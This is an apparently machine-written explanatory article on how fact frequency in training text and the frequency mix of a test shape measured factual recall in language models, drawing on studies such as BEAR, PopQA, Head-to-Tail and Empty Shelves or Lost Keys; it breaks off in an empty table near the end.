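# How the mix of frequent and rare facts in a test set affects measures of a language model's factual knowledge

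## What a factual test measures and how the frequency of a fact is counted

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, a long first phase in which developers run a very large body of text, such as Wikipedia or a scrape of the web, through the model and adjust its internal parameters until it predicts that text well. The model also learns facts from the text, so a well-trained model completes "The capital of Uganda is" with "Kampala". To find out how many facts a model has retained, researchers give it a factual test, a list of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right.

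The share of questions a model answers correctly depends on the questions as well as on the model. Models recall facts that appeared often in their training text much better than facts that appeared rarely, so a test of well-known facts produces a higher score than a test of obscure ones. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) proposed two corrections. One is an average that gives rare facts more weight, and the other is a curve, fitted to a model's answers, that relates recall to frequency. Both require knowing, for every fact in the test, whether the model answered correctly and how often its training text states the fact. The first is easy to obtain, but the second is an estimate, sometimes a rough one.

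### From facts to a score

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Uganda, has capital, Kampala). Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, holds facts in this form, and many factual tests draw their items from it. A template then turns each triple into a question or a sentence.

In a closed-book test, the model receives the question and no text to consult. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested models this way in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They gave each model four sample questions with answers to show the format, followed by the test question, and let it write to the end of the line. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched one of the accepted answers. Raw accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, with each question counting equally.

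Exact matching penalises correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, and it requires a model that writes from left to right. Masked models such as BERT fill gaps in sentences. LAMA, an earlier test for masked models, hid the object of a sentence and had the model guess it, but this works only if the model's vocabulary holds the answer as a single unit. For example, one version of BERT stores "Togo" whole, while another splits it in two. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) avoids these problems with a test that doesn't require the model to write anything.

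Each relation in BEAR has a template, such as "The capital of [X] is [Y].", and a fixed list of possible objects. For the subject Uganda, the testing program writes one complete sentence per option (Kampala, Thimphu, Buenos Aires, Bandar Seri Begawan). It then computes the log-likelihood the model assigns to each sentence. For a left-to-right model, this is the sum of the log probabilities of all tokens (words or fragments of words), each given the tokens before it. For a masked model, the program hides tokens in turn and adds up a comparable score.

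In an example from Wiland and colleagues, the sentence with Kampala scores −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8. Scores nearer zero mean a more likely sentence, so Kampala ranks first and the item counts as correct. The gap of 0.9 between the top two means that the model assigns the Kampala sentence about two and a half times the probability of the Bandar Seri Begawan sentence. Scoring whole sentences ranks the answers correctly because every option uses the same template. The log-likelihood of answer *a* given template *t* is log p(a, t) − log p(t), and log p(t) is the same for every option, so subtracting it doesn't change the order.

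BEAR contains 7,731 facts in 60 relations. In 46 of these relations, several subjects share an object, as many cities share a country, and the list of options has between 5 and 25 entries. In the other 14, every subject has a different object. Within each relation, every object is the right answer equally often, so a model gains nothing by always picking the most famous option. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" when theulated fact is its maker, and wrote three templates per relation because wording affects accuracy. On the capitals relation, one BERT model's accuracy fell by about 80% when the sentence used "governmental seat" instead of "capital".

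Random guessing on BEAR yields an accuracy of 4.7%. A model can therefore answer correctly by chance about a fact that was absent from its training data, so a recall curve drawn from BEAR results (the probability of a correct answer as a function of fact frequency) does not start at zero.

A larger version, BEAR-big, has 40,916 facts in 78 relations. Wiland and colleagues made BEAR from it by capping the number of answer options and dropping every subject and object whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. When several subjects shared an object, they then kept the most-viewed subjects. BEAR therefore has a larger share of familiar entities than BEAR-big, which matters when comparing scores on the two.

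### The long tail

A few facts appear very often in a corpus, and most appear rarely. Suppose a corpus states 10,000 different facts, and the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The most frequent fact appears 10,000 times, the second 5,000 times, the hundredth 100 times and the last one once. The corpus then contains about 98,000 statements of facts. The top 100 facts, 1% of the total, account for 53% of those statements. The bottom 9,000, known as the long tail, appear fewer than ten times each and account for 24%.

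Because of this shape, a test writer can fairly sample either the facts or the text and get very different shares of questions about rare facts. If the writer draws questions at random from the list of facts, 90% of them will concern facts that appear fewer than ten times. If the writer instead draws sentences at random from the corpus and turns each into a question, only 24% will.

Real tests differ about as much. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of persons, places, organisations, artworks and products in a training corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens and found a long tail of rarely mentioned entities for every type. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, mostly avoids such rare cases. The questions that Kandpal and colleagues examined often concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant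 documents. PopQA and EntityQuestions, two tests built from Wikidata triples, lean towards rare facts. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) searched for the tests' contents among triples extracted from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles, and found no match for 65% of the PopQA questions or 62% of the EntityQuestions ones. Unfiltered sampling can favour rare facts even more. In the Wikidata items that LAMA uses for "on which continent is this place?", the answer is Antarctica 72% of the time, because the database lists so many small islands near it.

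### What there is to count

Fact frequency is the estimated number of times a given fact appears in a model's pre-training data. Researchers sometimes use one of three other quantities instead, which are easier to obtain.

Entity frequency is the number of times an entity appears in the training text, regardless of what is said about it. Uganda can appear constantly in a corpus where the composer of its anthem is named only twice. Entity popularity is public interest in an entity. It is usually measured by views of the entity's Wikipedia page and does not come from the training text. Name frequency covers only one way of referring to an entity, so "NYT" and "The New York Times" have separate counts. Maekawa and colleagues count how often a subject occurs together with a relation, such as Uganda with any statement about its capital. This measure is more specific than entity frequency but less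 specific than fact frequency.

A model's answer to a factual question can depend on which name the question uses for its subject. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. In a preliminary trial with that model on PopQA questions, changing only the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of pairs.

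For standard names, however, Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy correlates more strongly with how often an entity appears under all its names than with how often the standard name appears. They computed the correlation for each frequency after removing the influence of the other. For Pythia-12B and questions that use the title of the Wikipedia article, the correlation was weak for the frequency of the entity under all its names, at 0.15, and −0.01 for the frequency of the title itself. Tests that take their names from Wikidata mostly use the standard one, so adding up the counts for all of an entity's names is a reasonable choice for them.

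### Counting in the training text

Christoph and colleagues measure a fact's frequency by counting the sentences that contain both its subject and its object. Their corpus is the English Wikipedia of November 2023, about five billion tokens, on which they also trained the models in their study. A program splits the corpus into sentences, reduces words to their base forms, ignores capitals and looks for the subject and object under any of their known aliases. In their example, a sentence that describes the Boeing 747 as an airliner "designed and manufactured by Boeing Commercial Airplanes" adds one to the count for the 747's manufacturer, and would do the same if it said only "Boeing".

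The program does not check whether a sentence states the relation, so a report of heavy rain in Kampala, Uganda, adds one to the count for the fact that Kampala is Uganda's capital. The program also misses statements that span two sentences or refer to the subject as "it" or "the aircraft". Christoph and colleagues assume that the counts are accurate enough to predict relative frequencies. They suggest entity linking, in which software uses context to decide which entity a name refers to, as a likely improvement.

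Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured how often searching for an entity by name retrieves passages about something else. They labelled the mentions of entities throughout the English Wikipedia using hyperlinks, an entity linker, and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. Then they searched for 1,000 entities, both with these labels and by name, and had a language model judge whether each passage concerned the entity. With the labels, at least 97% of passages did, however many they retrieved. The share fell to 84% when they matched the standard name with its capitals, and to 27% when they matched every alias regardless of capitals, since "buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal.

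The last variant is closest to the method of Christoph and colleagues, but the 27% figure probably makes that method look worse than it is. Their program requires the object to appear in the same sentence as the subject, which should screen out many stray matches, though fewer when both names are ambiguous.

Kandpal and colleagues measured how frequent a fact is by counting documents. They ran an entity linker over five corpora totaling 2.1 terabytes and stored, for every entity, a list of the documents that mention it. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They linked the test questions the same way. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" the two entities are Dante Alighieri and Florence, and the count is the number of documents on both lists. If a question named several entities, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer, which if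 anything raises the counts. They discarded questions with a count of zero as probable linking errors, which also removes any facts that are truly absent from the corpus.

They also checked the counts by hand, reading one randomly chosen document from those counted for each of 300 TriviaQA question-and-answer pairs. In 33% of cases, the document contained enough to answer the question. In another 27%, it contained relevant information but not the answer, for example naming the architect of the Chrysler Building without mentioning that it was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. The remaining 40% were no help. If only the first group is included, a count of 300 documents corresponds to roughly 100 that state the fact.

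Counting sentences and counting documents can give different frequencies for the same fact. A document that states a fact in five sentences adds five to the sentence count and one to the document count. A long article that mentions Dante at the top and Florence near the end adds one to the document count and nothing to the sentence count. A fact with ten occurrences in one study may therefore be rarer than a fact with ten occurrences in another.

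Counting pairs is noisy but worth the effort. Kandpal and colleagues found that, among questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the count for the question's entity alone or the answer's alone. Gottesman and colleagues compared several predictors of one model's accuracy on PopQA, including page views, and found that the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer predicted it best.

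A count from one corpus can partly stand in for a count from another. Kandpal and colleagues computed rank correlations between the document counts of TriviaQA questions in their five corpora. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.87, between Wikipedia and two of the web-based collections, to 0.97. But rank correlation compares only order, so the same fact may still appear a thousand times in one corpus and ten times in another. The same linker also processed every corpus, so it probably makes the same errors with names in all of them, which raises the correlation without making the counts more accurate.

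Agreement of this kind does not extend across languages. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the counting problem by inventing 2,048 facts about nonexistent things, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed paraphrases of each fact into the training text at target rates of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures per language. In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, an exposure in the other language was equivalent to 0.9% of an exposure in the language of the question. With 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. For models of these sizes, at least, the relevant count is the one in the language of the test.

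### Page views as a substitute

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count how often a fact appears in it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PopQA, uses the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article as a proxy for how often people discuss the subject on the web. Page views are public and do not depend on the model. However, they are counted per entity rather than per fact, so a question about Uganda's capital gets the same value as one about the composer of its anthem.

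In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) checked the page-view proxy on 22 open models. They estimated a model's familiarity with an entity from the average log-probability per token it assigns to the entity's name without surrounding text. The rank correlation between this familiarity and page views averaged 0.70, and ranged from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.85 for the largest. This evidence is indirect, because a name made of common words gets a high probability even if the model has rarely read about the entity.

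Mozafari and colleagues could compare page views with actual counts because the developers of the OLMo models publish the training text. For each of five types of entity, they sampled 5,000 entities and kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent. The rank correlation between page views and counts, averaged across the five types, was 0.755 for all 400 entities, 0.41 for the 200 most frequent and 0.10 for the 200 rarest.

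The correlation of 0.755 overstates how well page views stand in for counts, because the sample leaves out entities between the famous and the obscure. If page views only separated these two groups, and ordered the entities within each group at random, the correlation would still be 0.75. The narrow range of counts within a group does lower any correlation there. But the results of Mozafari and colleagues support using page views to separate famous entities from obscure ones, and don't support using them to tell a fact that appeared 3 times from one that appeared 30 times. Corrections for frequency depend most on finer distinctions like this one.

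### What counting errors do to a recall curve

Random errors in counting how often facts appear flatten the curve of recall against frequency. Suppose three groups of facts have true frequencies of 1, 10 and 100, and a model recalls 20%, 50% and 80% of them. The counting program wrongly moves one fact in five from both the lowest and highest groups into the middle one. It also moves one in five of the middle group's facts up and one in five down. The lowest group then includes some facts from a group with higher recall, and the highest group includes some from a group with lower recall, so the measured difference between the two shrinks.

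| True frequency | True recall | Measured recall with 100 facts in each group | Measured recall with 1,000, 100 and 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 100 | 80% | 74% | 59% |

With equal groups, the rise in measured recall from the lowest-frequency group to the highest shrinks from 60 points to 48. In the last column, which has a long tail of rare facts, the errors affect the groups unevenly. The 200 rare facts wrongly counted in the middle group outnumber the 60 that belong there, so measured recall at a frequency of 10 falls from 50% to 27%. The model, facts and error rate are the same in both columns, and only the mix of facts differs. A researcher who compared the two test sets at equal counted frequency would wrongly conclude that the second has harder facts.

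Systematic overcounting makes learning look slower than it is. If only a third of the counted documents state the fact, as in the strict reading of Kandpal and colleagues' check, every count is about three times too high. A model that recalls half of all facts after 10 statements then appears to need 30. On a logarithmic scale, the curve of recall against count shifts right but keeps its shape. Comparisons between models trained on the same text remain valid because the same inflated counts apply to all of them. Undercounting shifts the curve left. Christoph and colleagues note that it could lower x₀, the constant in their fitted curve that governs how often a model errs on facts with a count of zero.

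However, overcounting probably varies by relation. A country and its capital appear in the same sentence for many reasons, while a film and its screenwriter rarely do unless the text says who wrote the film. At the same counted frequency, fewer sentences actually state the capital than the screenwriter, so the capital will look harder to learn even if a model needs the same number of statements to learn either fact.

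## How recall rises with frequency

To draw a recall curve, researchers group test questions by fact frequency and compute the accuracy in each group. Frequencies range from one to millions, so the horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, and the step from 10 occurrences to 100 is as wide as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. The curve almost always rises for models that can answer factual questions at all. Researchers have shown why by adding invented facts to training text.

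### What each encounter with a fact does

Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each based on one batch of text. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how models learn individual facts during this process. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the usual text. They added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, that could not have been in the earlier training data. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 steps apart, while others appeared ten times in different wordings, or only once.

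After each step, Chang and colleagues measured the log probability that the model assigned to the correct ending of sentences about these subjects. The log probability jumped soon after each encounter with the passage, then declined while the model trained on other text. The next encounter raised it again before the earlier gain disappeared, so the gains accumulated. Forgetting slowed over time. The surviving share of the gain fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the last encounter doubled.

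How much a model gains from repeated encounters with a fact therefore depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.1%, and each encounter adds 0.5 to the natural logarithm of that probability. If 90% of the total gain survives until the next encounter, the gain levels off at 5, which raises the probability to about 15%. If the encounters are further apart and only half survives, the gain levels off at 1, and the probability never reaches 0.3%.

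Chang and colleagues infer that if the gap between encounters with a fact exceeds a certain length, the model loses the whole gain from one encounter before the next. They call this length the learnability threshold, and suggest that a model never learns facts that recur at longer intervals, however long it trains. They extrapolated the threshold from the rate of forgetting rather than observing it directly, and they expect it to vary from fact to fact.

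They also found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter than the smaller one, so recall curves should differ with model size. Word-for-word copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two had similar effects. This gives some support to counting copies and paraphrases alike.

Facts in ordinary training text follow the same pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares recall at six points during one model's training. The link between frequency and correct recall appears early and grows stronger as training continues.

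### Why limited capacity favours facts that recur

Models also have limited room for facts. Experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) put the limit at about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare training under such a limit to packing a knapsack. Training reduces the model's average error in predicting text, so it allocates capacity to whatever reduces that error most. Storing a fact helps only when the text states that fact, so the benefit is proportional to how often the fact appears.

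The model could instead use the same capacity to predict general web text better. If a model of size M has an error of C + A·M^(−α) on web text, extra capacity reduces that error at a rate of αA·M^(−α−1). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds this rate. The rate falls as M grows, so rarer facts become worth storing in larger models.

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 invented biographies, which they divided into 100 groups of different frequency and mixed into web text. For each model size M, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold was proportional to M^(−1.15), close to the M^(−1.28) they had predicted from the error on web text. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. On PopQA, where they used page views in place of frequency, the threshold also generally fell as model size increased in the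 Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, though at different rates.

Another of their experiments shows that the number of encounters with a fact does not predict recall on its own. They trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mixture in which 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the text. Even after about 3,000 encounters with each biography, the model's accuracy was near zero. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share of biographies exceeded 30%. Recall depended on how often a fact appeared relative to everything else the model could learn. A hundred occurrences in five billion tokens of Wikipedia are therefore not equivalent to a hundred in several trillion tokens of web text.

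In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020), BERT learned about 80% of artificial facts that appeared 100 times and almost none that appeared fewer than 15 times. A second experiment showed competition between facts by mixing facts that follow a general rule with exceptions to it. When each fact appeared once, BERT learned all the rule-following facts and about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, BERT learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the rule-following facts fell to about 90%.

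These artificial facts all have the same form, so a model tends to learn most of them at about the same frequency. Real facts vary in complexity and wording, so the frequency at which a model learns them varies too, and a curve that averages over many of them rises gradually.

### Early results on real models

Kandpal and colleagues provided the main early evidence on real models and real training text. They tested two open model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on TriviaQA. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, the largest model, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant training documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000, an average gain of at least ten points for each tenfold increase. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. The pattern was similar on Natural Questions,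 a test built from Google searches.

A rising curve doesn't prove that frequency causes recall, because questions about rare facts might also be worded more confusingly or have more doubtful answers. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by measuring how well people answer the same kind of question. They used items from Natural Questions that five people had answered, and scored each person against the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models.

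Bad wording or doubtful answers are therefore unlikely to explain the models' curve. But the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their results reflect reading rather than memory. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that people did better on rare facts because the questions are simpler and the articles shorter. Rare facts could still be harder to memorise at equal exposure.

To test for causation, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. Then they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. On questions that originally had few relevant documents, both models did similarly poorly. On questions that had many, the second model was much less accurate than the first.

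Because deleting the documents lowered accuracy, the experiment rules out easy guessing as the main reason models do well on questions about common facts. However, the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse in general, which may account for part of the drop. The experiment also compares only all the relevant documents with none, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model gains when ten documents become a hundred.

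*When Not to Trust Language Models* found a similar pattern on PopQA, using page views in place of document counts. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 0.4 for davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month. On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy was 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for davinci-003.

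Mallen and colleagues did not expect larger models of any practical size to recall many rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the BLOOM trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and estimated that competitive accuracy would take about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B. Both forecasts were based on models from 2022 and on the assumption that a wrong answer about a rare fact means the model had not learned it.

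### Newer tests and the shape of the curve

The curve levels off at both ends. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how accurately a model reproduced the bibliographic details of scientific papers, using citation counts as a stand-in for frequency. The fitted curve reached its midpoint at about 90 citations. Above 1,248 citations, the model reproduced the records almost word for word, so further exposure could hardly improve the score.

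In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found an S-shaped curve across many models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the details. In 16 of these models, from four families, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. In a straight-line fit to the middle of the curve, ten times as many publications raised the score by 8 points out of 100. Ten times as many parameters raised it by 22 points in the Llama family. The models could give any references on a topic, though, and probably gave well-known ones. Their scores on obscure topics may therefore be too high, which would make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is.

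Neither study counted individual facts in training text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did so in *NanoKnow* for nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pre-training corpus is public and searchable. For each question, they retrieved up to 100 documents and used another language model to check whether those containing the answer also answered the question. They then grouped questions by the number of confirmed documents, from 1–5 to 51 or more. For models with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled between the lowest group and the highest. Because the search stops at 100 documents, the top group combines moderately common facts with very common ones, and the study can't show how accuracy changes at higher frequencies.

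In the smallest nanochat model, with 561 million parameters, accuracy did not rise with frequency. Gu, Jedidi and Lin suggest that the model lacks the capacity to memorise facts. But it also answered only 2% to 3% of the Natural Questions items correctly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, compared with about 50% for the larger models. Its flat curve is therefore not evidence about memory, because the model could rarely give the right answer even when it didn't have to remember it.

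In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the training text of OLMo 2, a later version of OLMo, and compared questions about frequently mentioned entities with questions about entities whose names appear exactly once. A fact about one of these rare entities can appear at most once, unless the text refers to the entity in some other way. The questions were multiple-choice, and random guessing would get 25% right.

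| OLMo 2 model | Accuracy, frequent entities | Accuracy, entities named once | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 |
| 13 billion parameters | 87.7% | 60.9% | 26.8 |
| 32 billion parameters | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 |

Guessing makes these gaps look smaller than they are. If a model either recalls the answer or picks one of four options at random, the 7-billion-parameter model recalls 82% of the facts about frequent entities and 38% of those about entities named once, a gap of 44 points. For the largest model, the figures are 90% and 58%. Recall of rare facts improved clearly with model size, unlike in the early PopQA results. The score for entities named once is also hard to reconcile with a strict learnability threshold, although some answers may be easy to work out by elimination.

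Ye and colleagues also used probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether an answer is correct. For the 7-billion-parameter model, one kind of probe scored 84% on questions about entities named once and 82% on questions about frequent ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model stores rare facts but often fails to express them. A second kind of probe supports this conclusion less, scoring 91% for frequent entities and 76% for those named once. Probe scores also cannot be compared directly with accuracy, because the two measure different things. Stronger evidence comes from testing the same fact in different ways.

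### Stored but not recalled

A model can fail on a question because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but doesn't recall it when asked that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They built a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles and gave it to 13 models, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, which were among the strongest at the time.

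To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the word before the answer. For example, one article describes how three former members of a group called Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The model received the text as far as "along with bassist" and had to continue it. In a second task, the same text ended with a direct question. A fact counted as stored if, on either task, more than half of the model's gradable answers over eight attempts were correct.

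To test whether the model could recall the fact, Calderon and colleagues asked about it without providing the article. They asked for the bassist twice, in different wordings, and for the band twice. The model had to answer all four questions correctly. They ran these questions both with and without thinking, in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers. They always tested storage without thinking, so that the model could not work out a fact it had never stored.

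They then compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The results for Gemini-3-Pro are below. The recall figures cover only the facts that the model had stored.

| Gemini-3-Pro | Most-viewed articles | Least-viewed articles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
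| Recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Multiplying storage by recall gives the share of all facts that the model both stored and recalled. When the model answers without thinking, this share is 84% for the most-viewed articles and 60% for the least-viewed, a gap of 24 points. If the model had stored the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the gap would still be 21 points, so nearly all of it comes from recall. Other frontier models showed the same pattern.

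Smaller models store fewer facts. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not answer fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. In the three smallest Gemma3 models, the gap between frequent and rare facts was not clearly larger in recall than in storage. So the early view that models get rare facts wrong because they never learned them may well have been right about the models of that time.

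The exact sizes of the two gaps may be misleading. A model has to pass only one of two tasks to show that it has stored a fact, but it has to answer all four questions correctly to show recall, and the stricter standard can magnify a difference. If results on the four questions were independent, success rates of 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones on each question would produce recall of about 85% and 63%. Results on questions about the same fact tend to match, so the magnification is smaller than this, but the 21-point gap probably overstates the difference on any single question. The storage figures are close to 100%, which compresses the gap between them. The share of facts not stored was 0.5% for popular facts and 5.5% for rare ones, an elevenfold difference.

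The rare facts in this test are not very rare. Each comes from the opening of a Wikipedia article, a source that developers probably include in their training text and may repeat, so the results don't show that frontier models have stored facts that appear once on an obscure web page. Calderon and colleagues ranked facts by page views, and they expect the pattern to be stronger with actual frequency counts.

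### What thinking changes

Thinking improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. By thinking, the models trained to do so before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference should be smaller if thinking mainly helped models deduce answers or guess better, especially since these questions need no chain of reasoning. In the Gemma3 models, which have no such training, prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not narrow the gap between popular and rare facts.

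In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with such simple questions. They replaced the thinking text of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Most of the rest appears to come from related facts that the model recalls while thinking. When the researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer and supplied the rest with thinking turned off, most of the benefit remained. However, models that invented facts while thinking were more likely to give a wrong final answer.

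Models may not yet get the full benefit of thinking. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved their recall.

In a small model, a low score on rare facts therefore often means that the model lacks those facts, and the remedy is more parameters or more training text that states them. In a frontier model, at least for facts found in Wikipedia, it more often means that the model has the facts but fails to recall them when asked. Better prompts, more thinking or different post-training may then be enough to raise the score.

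The recall curve also depends on how researchers test the model. Turning on thinking narrows the gap between popular and rare facts in Gemini-3-Pro's combined storage and recall from 24 points to 17, although its training text and parameters are the same. Multiple-choice questions can change the curve because a model may recognise an answer that it can't produce unaided. Two models' curves are therefore comparable only if both answered in the same format and with the same thinking setting.

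## How the mix of frequent and rare facts sets raw accuracy

Raw accuracy is a weighted average. Sort a test's facts into frequency buckets, each covering a range such as 8 to 15 occurrences. If a share w_b of the facts falls in bucket b, and the model answers a share a_b of those correctly, then

raw accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The shares w_b add up to 1 and form the test's frequency profile, which the test writer chooses. The accuracies a_b are points on the model's recall curve and depend on both the model and the question format.

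For example, Christoph and colleagues tested a Llama-architecture model with 360 million parameters on BEAR. It answered correctly for 32.7% of the facts that occur fewer than 1,024 times in its training text, and for 85.4% of the facts that occur at least 1,024 times. Only 248 of BEAR's 7,731 facts, or 3.2%, are in the more frequent group. Raw accuracy is therefore 0.968 × 32.7% + 0.032 × 85.4%, or 34.4%. The frequent facts contribute less than three percentage points to this score because there are so few of them.

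A test's profile depends on the training corpus. If two models learned from different text, one may score higher only because the tested facts appear more often in its training text. Christoph and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their models on the same text.

### How far the level can move

Raw accuracy lies between the model's lowest and highest accuracy across the frequency buckets, and the share of test questions in each bucket determines where. When accuracy differs a lot between buckets, changing those shares can change the score a lot.

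Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this clearly in *Head-to-Tail*, although the models they tested are now old. They wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general topics, and divided the entities in each source into three groups by popularity. For film titles, they measured popularity by the number of votes on IMDb, an online film database. They ranked the titles by votes, added up the votes from the top, and cut the list where the running total reached one third and two thirds of all votes. The first group, the head, has 767 titles, the torso has 4,113, and the tail has the other 7.5 million, or 99.94% of the total.

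They then wrote equal numbers of questions about randomly chosen entities from each group, including about 1,000 per group for films and the people who make them. On the film questions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 59.3% of the head questions correctly, 55.0% of the torso questions and 10.9% of the tail questions. Because the three groups are the same size, its overall score on films is the average of these percentages, 41.7%.

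If each group is instead weighted by its number of titles, the score is 10.9%, because nearly all titles are in the tail. A slightly smaller share of the people in the database is in the tail (98.3%), and weighting the groups by their shares of people gives 11.7%. The same answers can therefore produce a score of about 42% or one of about 11% or 12%, depending on the weights.

Sun, Xu and colleagues cut the groups so that each has a third of the votes, which makes the equal thirds close to weighting by popularity. If people ask about films in proportion to the votes each film has, a third of their questions would fall in each group. The 41.7% score then estimates how often GPT-4 would answer these people correctly, while 11% estimates how much of the database it could recall.

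The first estimate is probably too low. Within each group, every entity had the same chance of selection, so a tail film with a few votes counted as much as one almost popular enough for the torso. In practice, people would ask more often about the better-known films within each group too. GPT-4 scored 46.0% on the most popular tenth of head questions across all subjects, compared with 40.3% on the whole head.

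The mix matters less when a model recalls frequent and rare facts at similar rates. On questions about books, GPT-4 scored 22.8% for the head, 24.3% for the torso and 16.9% for the tail, so any mix of these groups would give a score between 16.9% and 24.3%.

Test writers often choose equal groups because a random sample would include too few popular entities to measure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) describes a test that divides entities into three groups by how many Wikidata statements they have. The groups contain 62%, 33% and 5% of the entities, and the test takes 200 from each. This works well for measuring each group, but a plain average over all 600 would give the most popular 5% of entities a third of the weight.

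### How the gap between models changes

The difference between two models' scores on one test is also a weighted average of the differences in their accuracy in each bucket, with the bucket shares as weights. If one model leads by the same amount in every bucket, the mix doesn't affect the gap, but usually the lead varies. *Beyond Questions* compared GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout, and found that the effect of popularity differed from model to model.

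Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, was tested on the same film questions as GPT-4. It scored 39.2% on the head, 33.9% on the torso and 10.7% on the tail.

| Mix of film questions | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
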